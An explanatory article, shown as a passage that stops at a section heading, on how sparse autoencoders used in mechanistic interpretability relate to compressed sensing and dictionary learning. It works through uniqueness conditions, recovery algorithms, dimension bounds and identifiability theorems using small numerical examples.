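# Sparse autoencoders and compressed sensing: what changes when the dictionary must be learned

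## What do compressed sensing, dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders each try to recover?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few directions from a large collection that it learns during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, hope that each direction stands for one thing the larger network represents, such as a language, a topic or a person's name. The method spread quickly after 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 studies of it on language alone.

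Compressed sensing, an older theory from signal processing, gives conditions under which one can reconstruct a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. SAE researchers often cite it as a reason to expect that an SAE finds the directions a network really uses. But compressed sensing assumes that one knows the matrix that produced the measurements, and nobody knows that matrix for a trained neural network.

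### The model

All of this work starts from one equation:

x = Dz

Here x is an activation, a vector of d numbers read from one place inside a network while it processes one input. D is the dictionary, a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, a direction in the space of activations. The code z is a vector of m coefficients that give the amount of each atom in x. In practice the equation holds only approximately, and many authors add a constant vector b. This changes little, because b can be treated as one more atom whose coefficient is always 1, as in *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on SAE design.

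A code is k-sparse if at most k of its coefficients are non-zero, and the positions of the non-zero coefficients form its support. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the activation has dimensions (m > d).

The smallest interesting case has d = 2 and three atoms, each of length 1:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

The code z = (0, 0, 2) produces the activation x = (1.2, 1.6). This code is 1-sparse, and its support is the third position. Recovering z from x is harder, because there are two equations and three unknowns. The codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 1) give the same activation. Of all the codes that produce x, (0, 0, 2) has the fewest non-zero coefficients, so choosing the sparsest code recovers the right one.

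Sparsity does not always determine a unique code, though. For example, no single atom points in the direction of x = (2, 1), and both (2, 1, 0) and (1.25, 0, 1.25) reproduce it with two atoms and no negative coefficients. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that without conditions on D, several sparse codes can represent the same activation equally well, even when D is fixed.

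Now suppose that D is also unknown. A different dictionary that contains the atom (0.894, 0.447) represents x = (2, 1) with a single coefficient of about 2.24, which is sparser than the first dictionary allows. We can't determine from this one activation which dictionary produced it, so any evidence about D has to come from many activations together.

### Three problems with the same equation

Which parts of the equation one already has makes a large difference to what one can hope to recover.

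| Problem | Given | Sought |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | D and one activation x | the sparse code z of that activation |
| Dictionary learning | N activations | D and the code of every activation |
| Known codes | N activations together with their codes | D, or an encoder that outputs the codes of new activations |

In compressed sensing, D is usually known in advance because an engineer designed the measuring device. Each activation is then a separate problem with m unknowns.

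In dictionary learning, only the activations are known. *AbsTopK* identifies the main challenge as estimating the dictionary and the codes jointly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained their main dictionary, which had 4,096 atoms, on 8 billion activations of 512 dimensions from a one-layer language model. The dictionary has about 2 million unknown entries, and each activation adds 4,096 unknown coefficients but only 512 measured numbers. The problem has a chance of a definite answer only if we assume that nearly all of those coefficients are zero.

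Dictionary learning can recover the true dictionary only up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms. Reordering the atoms and their coefficients together leaves every activation unchanged, as does doubling an atom and halving its coefficient, or flipping the sign of both.

If the codes are known, finding D is ordinary linear regression. With the activations as the columns of a matrix X and their codes as the columns of Z, the solution is D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹, provided that no atom's coefficients are a fixed linear combination of the others'. The codes are rarely known outside synthetic experiments, where the experimenter generates them. Labeling inputs for a chosen concept comes close, but a label usually records only whether the concept is present, not how strongly. SAEs are used to discover new concepts, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of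 mechanistic interpretability, find that such supervised methods perform well on the concepts they target but cannot discover new ones.

The vocabulary in this literature is slippery. Some authors use "sparse coding" for finding z with D fixed, others for finding both.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Classical dictionary learning writes the search for D and the codes as one optimisation problem. Over all dictionaries with atoms of length 1, and over all codes z₁, …, z_N, minimise

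Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁ )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, weighted by λ. K-SVD and similar algorithms alternate between solving for the codes with D fixed and using those codes to improve D.

An SAE replaces the separate search for each code with a single function, the encoder:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

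x̂ = Dz + b

W is a learned matrix with m rows, b and c are learned constant vectors, and σ is a simple non-linear function that sets most entries to zero. The second line is the linear decoder, and the columns of D are the dictionary. Training adjusts W, D, b and c together to make the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping z sparse.

Designs differ mainly in σ. In the three-atom example, suppose the rows of W are the atoms and b is zero. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the encoder first computes the scores 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The first two atoms score highly because they overlap with a₃, even though the true code does not use them, so σ has to set their scores to zero.

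| Function | Rule | Code obtained from the scores (1.2, 1.6, 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | add the constant c, then set negative entries to zero | (0, 0, 0.4) with c = −1.6 for every atom |
| TopK | keep the k largest entries, set the rest to zero | (0, 0, 2) with k = 1 |
| JumpReLU | keep an entry unchanged if it exceeds its learned threshold, otherwise set it to zero | (0, 0, 2) with a threshold of 1.8 |

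ReLU finds the right support here, but the shift that removes the wrong atoms also cuts the right coefficient from 2 to 0.4. A trained SAE can partly compensate, since W need not equal the transpose of D. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did set them equal in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, partly to save memory and partly because they expected the same direction to detect and define a feature.

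The loss for a ReLU encoder is the familiar one, averaged over the activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The number of non-zero coefficients measures sparsity more directly than the ℓ1 norm, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. The ℓ1 norm has a usable gradient, but it penalises the size of coefficients as well as their number, and so shrinks them. TopK needs no penalty because it fixes the number of active atoms. JumpReLU keeps a penalty but does not shrink the coefficients that remain non-zero.

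Atoms must have length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the ℓ1 penalty without making the code sparser. For example, replacing a₃ with an atom twice as long, (1.2, 1.6), and halving its coefficient from 2 to 1 halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Repeated rescaling could drive the penalty towards zero. Fixing the length also removes the ambiguity of scale, and the ambiguity of sign disappears because a ReLU code is never negative, so only the order of the atoms remains ambiguous.

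An SAE is a form of dictionary learning because it receives only activations and has to produce both a dictionary and codes. It solves a restricted version of the problem, in which every code must be the output of one encoder. For the same number of atoms and the same λ, its loss can never fall below the best value for freely chosen codes, and this restriction causes the amortisation gap. Barez and colleagues explain that solving afresh for each activation does not scale to modern language models, whereas the encoder needs only one matrix multiplication and a threshold.

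The experimenter chooses the number of atoms m before training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes m from the unknown number of features in the network and treats the learned columns only as candidate estimates of the true directions. The loss also has no term for how close the learned D is to the true dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues call recovery "a separate endpoint" from the reconstruction and sparsity that training optimizes. An experimenter can check recovery directly in synthetic data, where the generating dictionary is known, but not in a language model.

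### How compressed sensing entered interpretability

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and allowing some overlap between the directions. A feature here is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. In the notation above, superposition means that x = Dz holds with m greater than d.

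Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can do this when features are usually absent. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, partly because neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

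Elhage and colleagues first used compressed sensing to argue that superposition is possible. Squeezing a vector into fewer dimensions normally destroys information, but if the vector is sparse, one can often recover it. They also used a bound from the field to limit how many features a network can fit into d dimensions. Recovering every k-sparse code of length m requires d to grow at least in proportion to k log(m/k).

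"Toy Models of Superposition" notes that compressed sensing uses general optimisation methods, which are in principle much more powerful than the single layer in its toy network. Compressed sensing also requires a matrix with special structure, whereas a network learns its own matrix and may ignore some features altogether. The paper explains that someone who can already enumerate the features can use their directions, together with compressed sensing, to unfold an activation into its code. It describes finding the directions as a separate, "relatively standard" sparse coding problem (in the sense that includes learning the dictionary D), although a very large one with an unknown number of features.

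The AI safety company Conjecture took up that task in the same year. Its interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested a single-layer autoencoder with an ℓ1 penalty on a toy dataset built from features the researchers had chosen. The autoencoder recovered those features, contrary to some of the researchers' initial expectations. This was evidence that such an autoencoder can learn D, but only from data made to fit the model.

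Two papers then brought SAEs to language models in the autumn of 2023, and they drew on the theory in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that reconstruction with an ℓ1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data, citing the Conjecture experiment and a 2022 textbook by John Wright and Yi Ma. In that sentence they stated no conditions and did not separate results for known dictionaries from results for learned ones.

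Bricken and colleagues treated compressed sensing as the "inner problem" of dictionary learning, which is to compute the coefficients for each activation given the feature directions. They noted that the exact form of this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is believed to exist. After trying several classical algorithms, they chose the SAE, which they called a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". They preferred it partly because it could handle billions of activations, and partly because they worried that stronger methods might recover features that the network itself cannot access, since a network layer cannot solve hard optimisation problems.

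Summaries of the argument tend to blur this distinction. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) sets out a three-step route from activations to interpretable features. According to its overview of the second step, compressed sensing theory shows that sparse coding recovers the original features "up to permutations". But when D is given, its columns have a fixed order, so there is no permutation ambiguity. The ambiguity arises only in dictionary learning, where D must be learned, and the classical theorems of compressed sensing do not cover that case.

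People thus often mistake a guarantee about z given D for a guarantee about D. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that a network builds the activation (2, 1) from two units of a₁ and one unit of a₂, and that an SAE has learned the rival dictionary with the atom (0.894, 0.447). The SAE's code has one non-zero coefficient, its reconstruction is exact, and no other code for that dictionary is as sparse. The code meets the standards of compressed sensing for recovering z, but the network does not use that atom.

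## What can be guaranteed when the dictionary is known?

Even if the true dictionary D is known, when it has more columns (m) than rows (d), the equation x = Dz has infinitely many solutions for the code z behind an activation x. Some non-zero vector n then satisfies Dn = 0, and adding any multiple of n to a code leaves the activation unchanged.

The three atoms of the earlier example satisfy 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ − a₃ = 0, so here n = (0.6, 0.8, −1). All the codes of x = (1.2, 1.6) therefore lie on one line:

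z = (0, 0, 2) + t(0.6, 0.8, −1)

The two alternative codes from before are the points t = 1 and t = 2, and only t = 0 gives a 1-sparse code.

### When a sparse code is unique

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. The k-sparse codes of a dictionary are unique exactly when its spark exceeds 2k. The theorem goes back to Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, and kammerer (2013), in *uniqueness of a sparse solution*, gives a short proof of both directions:

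- Suppose that two different k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. So some set of 2k or fewer columns is linearly dependent, and the spark is at most 2k.
- Suppose that the spark is at most 2k. Then Du = 0 for some non-zero u with at most 2k non-zero entries. Put up to k of these entries in a vector p and the rest, with their signs reversed, in a vector q, so that u = p − q. Now p and q are different k-sparse codes, and Dp = Dq.

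No two atoms in the example are parallel, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active atom are unique because twice the number of active atoms, 2, is less than the spark. Uniqueness fails with two active atoms, and the activation (2, 1), for example, has the codes (2, 1, 0) and (1.25, 0, 1.25).

The spark can never exceed d + 1. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009), a review of the field, points out that a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers reaches this maximum with probability 1. Every code with at most d/2 active atoms is then unique. If 100 features out of a million were active at once, 200 dimensions would be enough to make the code unique. But the theorem provides no practical way to find the code, and it assumes that x contains no noise.

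SAE codes are usually non-negative, and this can restore uniqueness when the spark is too small. For example, three atoms in the plane at 120° to each other have spark 3. They sum to zero, so two codes give the same activation exactly when they differ by a multiple of (1, 1, 1). With signs allowed, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) are codes of the same activation. If codes must be non-negative with at most two active atoms, each code has at least one zero coefficient. Adding a positive multiple of (1, 1, 1) makes all three atoms active, and subtracting one makes the zero coefficient negative, so no other allowed code gives the same activation. Non-negativity has a similar effect on the opposite pairs in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. An atom and its negative are linearly dependent, so the spark is 2 and even 1-sparse codes are ambiguous unless negative coefficients are forbidden.

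Requiring codes to be non-negative does not always make them unique. In the original example, both codes of (2, 1) are non-negative. For larger matrices, *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* (Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky, 2008) shows that if all the atoms lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin, a sufficiently sparse non-negative code is the only non-negative code for its input, even when dense codes are allowed. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) shows that uniqueness among all non-negative codes is impossible without this condition. The atoms at 120° do not meet it, so their codes are unique only because at most two atoms may be active.

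### Mutual coherence and restricted isometry

Finding the spark requires searching through sets of columns, and Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) proved in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* that this is NP-hard. Mutual coherence, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, so it can be found by comparing the atoms in pairs. In the three-atom example, μ = 0.8, from a₂ and a₃.

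Coherence gives a lower bound on the spark, 1 + 1/μ. A k-sparse code is therefore unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.125, so the condition covers only k = 1. The condition is very strict for large dictionaries, because μ cannot fall much below 1/√d when m is much larger than d. A dictionary of a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions has a μ of at least about 0.0156, so the condition covers at most 32 active atoms. Such a dictionary could have a spark of 4,097, which would make codes unique up to 2,048 active atoms. Covering 100 active atoms by coherence alone would take about 38,000 dimensions.

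The restricted isometry property (RIP) takes whole groups of atoms into account. A dictionary has the RIP of order s with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every s-sparse z. The smallest δ that works is δₛ. The link to uniqueness is direct: two k-sparse codes differ by a vector with at most 2k non-zero entries, and if δ₂ₖ is below 1, D cannot send that vector to zero.

If δ₂ₖ < 1/√2 (about 0.707), minimising the ℓ1 norm recovers every k-sparse code exactly. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three atoms have δ₂ = 0.8, which is above the threshold, yet ℓ1 minimisation still recovers every 1-sparse code.

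### Finding the code

The obvious method is to try every support and keep the smallest one that reproduces x. For a million atoms and k = 100, there are about 10⁴⁴² supports. The problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Practical methods replace the search with an easier computation, which gives the same answer under certain conditions.

**ℓ1 minimisation**, also called basis pursuit, finds the code with the smallest ‖z‖₁ among those that satisfy Dz = x. This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. On the line of codes for (1.2, 1.6), the ℓ1 norm is 2 at (0, 0, 2), 2.4 at (0.6, 0.8, 1) and 2.8 at (1.2, 1.6, 0), so the method returns the sparsest code. For (2, 1), it returns (1.25, 0, 1.25), with norm 2.5, which is wrong if the network used (2, 1, 0), with norm 3.

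Noise makes exact equality the wrong demand, so the usual version minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ instead. An algorithm called ISTA does this for one activation by starting from z = 0 and repeating these steps:

1. Compute the residual r = x − Dz, the part of x that the current code leaves unexplained.
2. Add Dᵀr/L to z, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD.
3. Move every coefficient towards zero by λ/L, stopping at zero.

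FISTA is a faster variant. It takes each step from a point extrapolated from the last two codes.

With x = (1.2, 1.6) and λ = 0.1, L is 2 and the first pass of ISTA gives (0.55, 0.75, 0.95), with all three atoms active. Each later pass moves about 0.01 more weight to a₃. After roughly a hundred passes, the code settles at (0, 0, 1.9). The support is correct, but the penalty makes the coefficient slightly too small.

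**Orthogonal matching pursuit** (OMP) builds the support one atom at a time. It starts with an empty support and the residual r = x, and then repeats:

1. Compute the inner product of each atom with r, and add the atom with the largest absolute value to the support.
2. Refit the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares.
3. Recompute r, and stop if it is small enough.

In the example the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so OMP chooses a₃, fits a coefficient of 2 and stops. OMP never drops an atom it has chosen, so an early mistake can lead to a poor result.

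Coherence limits such mistakes. Suppose k atoms are active and the largest coefficient has size c. The atom with that coefficient scores at least c(1 − μ(k − 1)), since each of the other k − 1 atoms can lower its score by at most cμ. An inactive atom scores at most cμk. OMP is therefore sure to pick an active atom if 1 − μ(k − 1) > μk, which rearranges to k < ½(1 + 1/μ). After the refit, the residual is again a combination of the same k atoms, so the same argument applies at each step until OMP has found them all. ℓ1 minimisation succeeds under the same inequality, though the proof is different. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a broader condition that covers both methods.

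Both methods usually recover much denser codes than the inequality guarantees. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a 100-by-200 Gaussian matrix with coherence 0.424, for which the inequality covers only codes with one active atom. They tested 100 random codes at each level of sparsity, and both methods recovered the codes with up to 26 active atoms. The guarantee is weaker because it has to hold for the worst code on the worst dictionary with that coherence, while the experiment tested typical codes on a random dictionary.

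### Recovery under noise

Real activations fit the model only approximately, so it matters how errors in x carry over to z. Suppose x = Dz + e, where the noise e has length at most ε. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, showed that recovery can be stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has favourable structure, although in general it is not. For ℓ1 minimisation with an allowed error of ε, the review by Bruckstein and colleagues gives the bound

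‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − μ(4k − 1)), if k < ¼(1 + 1/μ)

With μ = 0.05 and k = 4, the error in the recovered code is at most 4ε. OMP is guaranteed to find the exact support, with an error of at most about 1.1ε, only if the smallest active coefficient exceeds about 3.1ε. It may miss weaker features.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a similar classical result for RIP. If δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.414, the error of ℓ1 minimisation is at most proportional to the noise. For codes that are only approximately sparse, there is an extra error that depends on the coefficients outside the k largest.

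### How many dimensions it takes

Random matrices, such as those with independent Gaussian entries, satisfy the RIP with high probability once d is of order k log(m/k). The number of dimensions thus grows linearly with the number of active features and only logarithmically with the total number. Stable recovery requires d to be at least of this order. Elhage and colleagues restate the bound in terms of the fraction p of the m features that is active at a time, so that d must be at least of order m·p·log(1/p). With p = 1/10,000 and a constant of one, that allows about 1,100 features per dimension.

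All this assumes a nonlinear method such as ℓ1 minimisation. A linear read-out is simpler because it estimates each coefficient as the inner product of x with one fixed vector. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied how many dimensions a linear read-out needs when every coefficient lies between −1 and 1 and every estimate must be within some tolerance, for every k-sparse code. They proved that order k² log m dimensions are enough and that order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary.

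The k² comes from interference. If the read-out vectors are the atoms themselves, each active atom adds an error of at most μ to the estimate for any other feature, and in the worst case all k errors have the same sign. To keep the total error within a fixed tolerance, μ must shrink like 1/k. Random atoms have μ of about √(log m/d), so d has to grow like k² log m. Better read-out vectors do not remove the problem, and neither do the bias and activation function of an SAE encoder.

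Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put numbers on the difference. For a million features with 100 active, they give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear read-out, and note that a typical transformer has 4,096. The figures are the two formulas with every constant set to one:

k ln(m/k) = 100 × 9.21 ≈ 920

k² ln(m/k) / ln k = 10,000 × 9.21 / 4.61 ≈ 20,000

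No one has proved that either figure is a threshold for these values. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses the expression k ln(m/k) in its simulations, with the caveat that the true threshold may differ by a constant factor. The linear figure has even less support, because the lower bound by Garg and colleagues applies only to tolerances above √5·k^1.5/√m, which is about 2.2 here. A read-out that always returned zero would never be off by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Their proof that order k² log m dimensions are enough doesn't help either, since at a tolerance of 0.5 it requires over 2 million dimensions, more than there are features.

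Other results give explicit constants. Bruckstein and colleagues report a sharp threshold for ℓ1 minimisation on typical codes with a Gaussian dictionary, d ≈ 2k ln(m/d) when m is much larger than d. *Extreme principal minors of Wishart and deformed GOE matrices* (2026) derives a number of dimensions that suffices for every k-sparse code at once, though only in the limit of large m with k fixed. For linear read-out, Vompa does not require one dictionary to work for every support. If the support is fixed and the dictionary is drawn at random, the interference terms partly cancel, and order k log m dimensions are enough.

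| Goal | Formula | Dimensions for m = 1,000,000, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A unique code, Gaussian D, no noise | 2k | 200 |
| ℓ1 minimisation, typical code, Gaussian D | 2k ln(m/d) | 1,325 |
| ℓ1 minimisation, every code, Gaussian D (sufficient) | 23.2 k ln m | 32,000 |
| Linear read-out, fixed support, tolerance 0.5, 1% failure (sufficient) | 8k ln(200m) | 15,300 |

So 4,096 dimensions are enough for ℓ1 minimisation on typical codes, if D resembles a random matrix. The known guarantee for every code requires about eight times as many, though that count may be much too high. Linear read-out appears to need roughly ten times as many dimensions as ℓ1 minimisation on typical codes, rather than k times as many. The 15,300 is also a conservative estimate, so the real factor is probably smaller.

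Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, reach the same scaling for a single ReLU step with a known dictionary. They prove that, for binary codes with random supports, the step finds the support with high probability when up to order d/log m features are active. The dictionary must have low coherence and be nearly tight, meaning that its atoms cover all directions almost evenly.

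### What the guarantees assume about D

Every result above for ℓ1 minimisation or OMP concerns one activation at a time. The method computes z from x and D alone, without training data, so an unfamiliar combination of features is no harder to recover than a familiar one if both are equally sparse. Barin-Pacela and colleagues checked this on synthetic data. FISTA with the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly, even for combinations that they had held out of the training data for the comparison SAEs.

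An engineer who designs a sensor also chooses D, and can fill it with random numbers because the result will probably have the RIP. Randomness helps because good matrices are surprisingly hard to write down explicitly. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, describes a long-standing obstacle at k of about √d, which only one explicit construction had overcome without unproved assumptions, and then only slightly. In November 2026, *Explicit restricted isometries with $k=m^{2/3-o(1)}$* (Kümmerle, 2026) raised the exponent of d from just over 1/2 to nearly 2/3 (the m in the title is the number of rows, d here). Random matrices allow k to be almost proportional to d.

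An engineer can also check D directly by computing its coherence. For a million atoms this takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, which is feasible, but coherence guarantees recovery only for very sparse codes. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (2012) proves that testing whether a given matrix satisfies RIP is NP-hard, so for RIP the engineer relies on knowing how D was constructed.

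A neural network's dictionary comes from training rather than a random draw. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that applying a recovery guarantee to a trained network requires checking the matrix property that the guarantee needs. Researchers have measured approximate versions of the RIP on the dictionaries of trained SAEs, but a good result applies to the SAE's learned dictionary, not to the network's own.

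## When do the data alone determine an unknown dictionary?

When the dictionary D is unknown as well as the codes, many dictionaries reproduce the same activations exactly, and they can differ from D in more than the harmless order, sign and scale of their atoms. For any invertible m-by-m matrix M,

x = Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z)

so the dictionary DM fits every activation as well as D does, with M⁻¹z as the code. An overcomplete dictionary allows even more alternatives. As Sun and Huang (2025) point out in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, one can first add to z any vector n with Dn = 0 and then multiply by M⁻¹.

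These dictionaries all have the same reconstruction error, so only sparsity can distinguish them. For an alternative dictionary to remain possible, M⁻¹ must turn every code in the data into another sparse code, which is harder when the codes are more varied. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) covers the extreme case, showing that if M⁻¹ turns every possible k-sparse code into a k-sparse code, with k smaller than m, then M can only reorder and rescale the atoms.

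### Atoms that always appear together

Real data contain only some of the possible codes, so a wrong dictionary can still fit the data. Suppose that the atoms a₁ = (1, 0, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 0) are always active together, in amounts that differ by at most a factor of two, and that we replace them with b₁ = (0.894, 0.447, 0) and b₂ = (0.447, 0.894, 0).

| Activation | Coefficients of a₁ and a₂ | Coefficients of b₁ and b₂ |
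|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 and 1 | 2.24 and 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2.24 |

The new atoms reproduce every activation exactly with nonnegative coefficients, using at most two atoms and sometimes only one. The ℓ1 norm of the coefficients is also about 25% lower in every case, so an ℓ1 penalty favours the wrong dictionary. If negative coefficients are allowed, any two non-parallel vectors in the plane containing a₁ and a₂ reproduce the activations exactly. The activations determine that plane, but not the directions of a₁ and a₂ within it.

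A third atom, a₃ = (0, 0, 1), can distinguish a₁ and a₂ from b₁ and b₂ if it sometimes appears with a₁ but without a₂. If k = 2 and the data include a₁ + a₃, a dictionary of b₁, b₂ and a₃ fails because it needs all three atoms to represent this activation, and only two are allowed. The activations that use a₁ and a₂ lie in one plane, those that use a₁ and a₃ lie in another, and the two planes meet only in the line through a₁. Several supports that share only one atom therefore help identify that atom.

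### The uniqueness theorem

The main theorem of Hillar and Sommer, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2015, turns this idea into a guarantee. It has two conditions:

- D satisfies the condition that makes k-sparse codes unique in compressed sensing: its spark exceeds 2k, or its columns are all linearly independent.
- The data contain at least k·(m choose k) activations from every support, and any k codes with the same support are linearly independent. Here (m choose k) is the number of possible supports.

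Suppose another dictionary D′ with m atoms also reproduces every activation exactly with k-sparse codes. By the theorem, D′ is D with its atoms reordered and rescaled (possibly by negative factors), and the codes agree once this reordering and rescaling are accounted for.

The proof is short for k = 1, where one activation per atom is enough:

1. Take the m activations x₁ = a₁, …, x_m = a_m. Since the spark exceeds 2, no atom is zero and no two atoms are parallel.
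2. D′ reproduces each activation with a single column, so every atom aᵢ is a non-zero multiple of some column of D′.
3. If aᵢ and aⱼ were multiples of the same column, they would be parallel. So the m atoms correspond to m different columns, which are all the columns of D′.

So D′ contains the atoms of D, possibly reordered and individually rescaled. Once we match the order and scales, the spark condition allows only one k-sparse code for each activation, so the codes agree too.

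For larger k, a single activation no longer isolates an atom, so the proof compares subspaces first:

1. All activations with support S lie in the k-dimensional subspace that the atoms in S span. D′ may give these activations different supports, but it has only (m choose k) supports to choose from. Since there are k times as many activations, at least k of them must get the same support S′.
2. These k activations are linearly independent, so they span the whole subspace of S. They also lie in the subspace of S′, which has at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces are equal.
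3. Every subspace spanned by k atoms of D is therefore also spanned by k atoms of D′. If two supports share k − 1 atoms, their subspaces meet exactly in the span of the shared atoms. Intersecting subspaces in this way matches the spans of k − 1 atoms.
4. Repeating the step leads down to single atoms, where the argument for k = 1 applies.

For three linearly independent atoms and k = 2, this means finding three planes and intersecting them in pairs. The atoms lie along the three lines of intersection.

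Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, had already proved a version that requires only k + 1 activations per support, but under stronger assumptions. Any k + 1 codes with the same support must span k dimensions, and any k + 1 codes with different supports must span k + 1. They also assumed that the rival dictionary and its codes meet the same conditions. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object that this comes close to assuming uniqueness, though they grant that it is mild in practice.

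Cohen and Gillis also give an example that shows why some such assumption is necessary. It uses two different dictionaries, each with three atoms in three dimensions, and k = 2. Each pair of atoms spans a plane, so each dictionary has three planes. Each plane of one dictionary crosses each plane of the other in a line, which gives nine lines, and the data consist of one activation on each line. Every plane of either dictionary then contains three activations, so the data meet the count of k + 1 per support. But either dictionary can reproduce every activation with two atoms, so the data do not determine which dictionary is correct. Random data would line up like this with probability zero.

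### How many activations are enough

The number of activations that these theorems require grows with the number of possible supports, which is 560 for m = 16 and k = 3 and about 3 × 10⁹⁶ for m = 4,096 and k = 40.

| Guarantee | Sufficient number of activations | m = 16, k = 3 | m = 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of codes works for every D that meets the spark condition | k(m choose k)² | 940,800 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
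| The same, with small noise and only m different supports | m(k − 1)(m choose k) + m | 17,936 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Given D, random coefficients on every support work with probability 1 | (k + 1)(m choose k) | 2,240 | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |

SAEs are trained on hundreds of millions of activations, or 8 billion in Anthropic's one-layer study. Even if all 8 billion had different supports, they would cover only about one in 10⁸⁷ of the possible supports. So no SAE of this size meets the conditions in the last row, and no feasible amount of data would be enough.

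The second row comes from *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, where Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) found that the data need not contain every support. It is enough that, for each atom, the supports containing it have no other atom in common, and that every atom belongs to the same number of supports. For m = 16 and k = 3, one can arrange the atoms in a circle and use the 16 sets of three neighbours. Atom 3, for example, is then the only atom in all of {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}. This reduces the number of supports from 560 to 16, but each support still needs 1,121 activations, because the rival dictionary could spread them over any of its own 560 supports.

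Their theorem also covers noise. Suppose that each activation contains noise of length at most η, and that a rival dictionary with k-sparse codes reproduces each noisy activation to within η. If η is below a certain threshold, every atom of D matches a column of the rival to within 2Cη after reordering and rescaling. The constant C depends on D and on the codes, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute it in general. The threshold depends on C, and the theorem guarantees nothing for noise above it.

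The number of atoms matters too. Garfinkle and Hillar show that, under their conditions, no dictionary with fewer than m atoms can reproduce the data. If the rival has more than m, only some of the true atoms are sure to be among its columns. In the circular arrangement, each extra atom reduces the guaranteed number by k − 1. With m = 4,096 and k = 40, 105 extra atoms leave a guarantee for just one true atom. An experimenter who does not know how many features a network has could easily overshoot by 105, which is less than 3%. (Other arrangements of supports tolerate more, and losing the guarantee does not mean that recovery fails.)

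### Why far fewer activations may do

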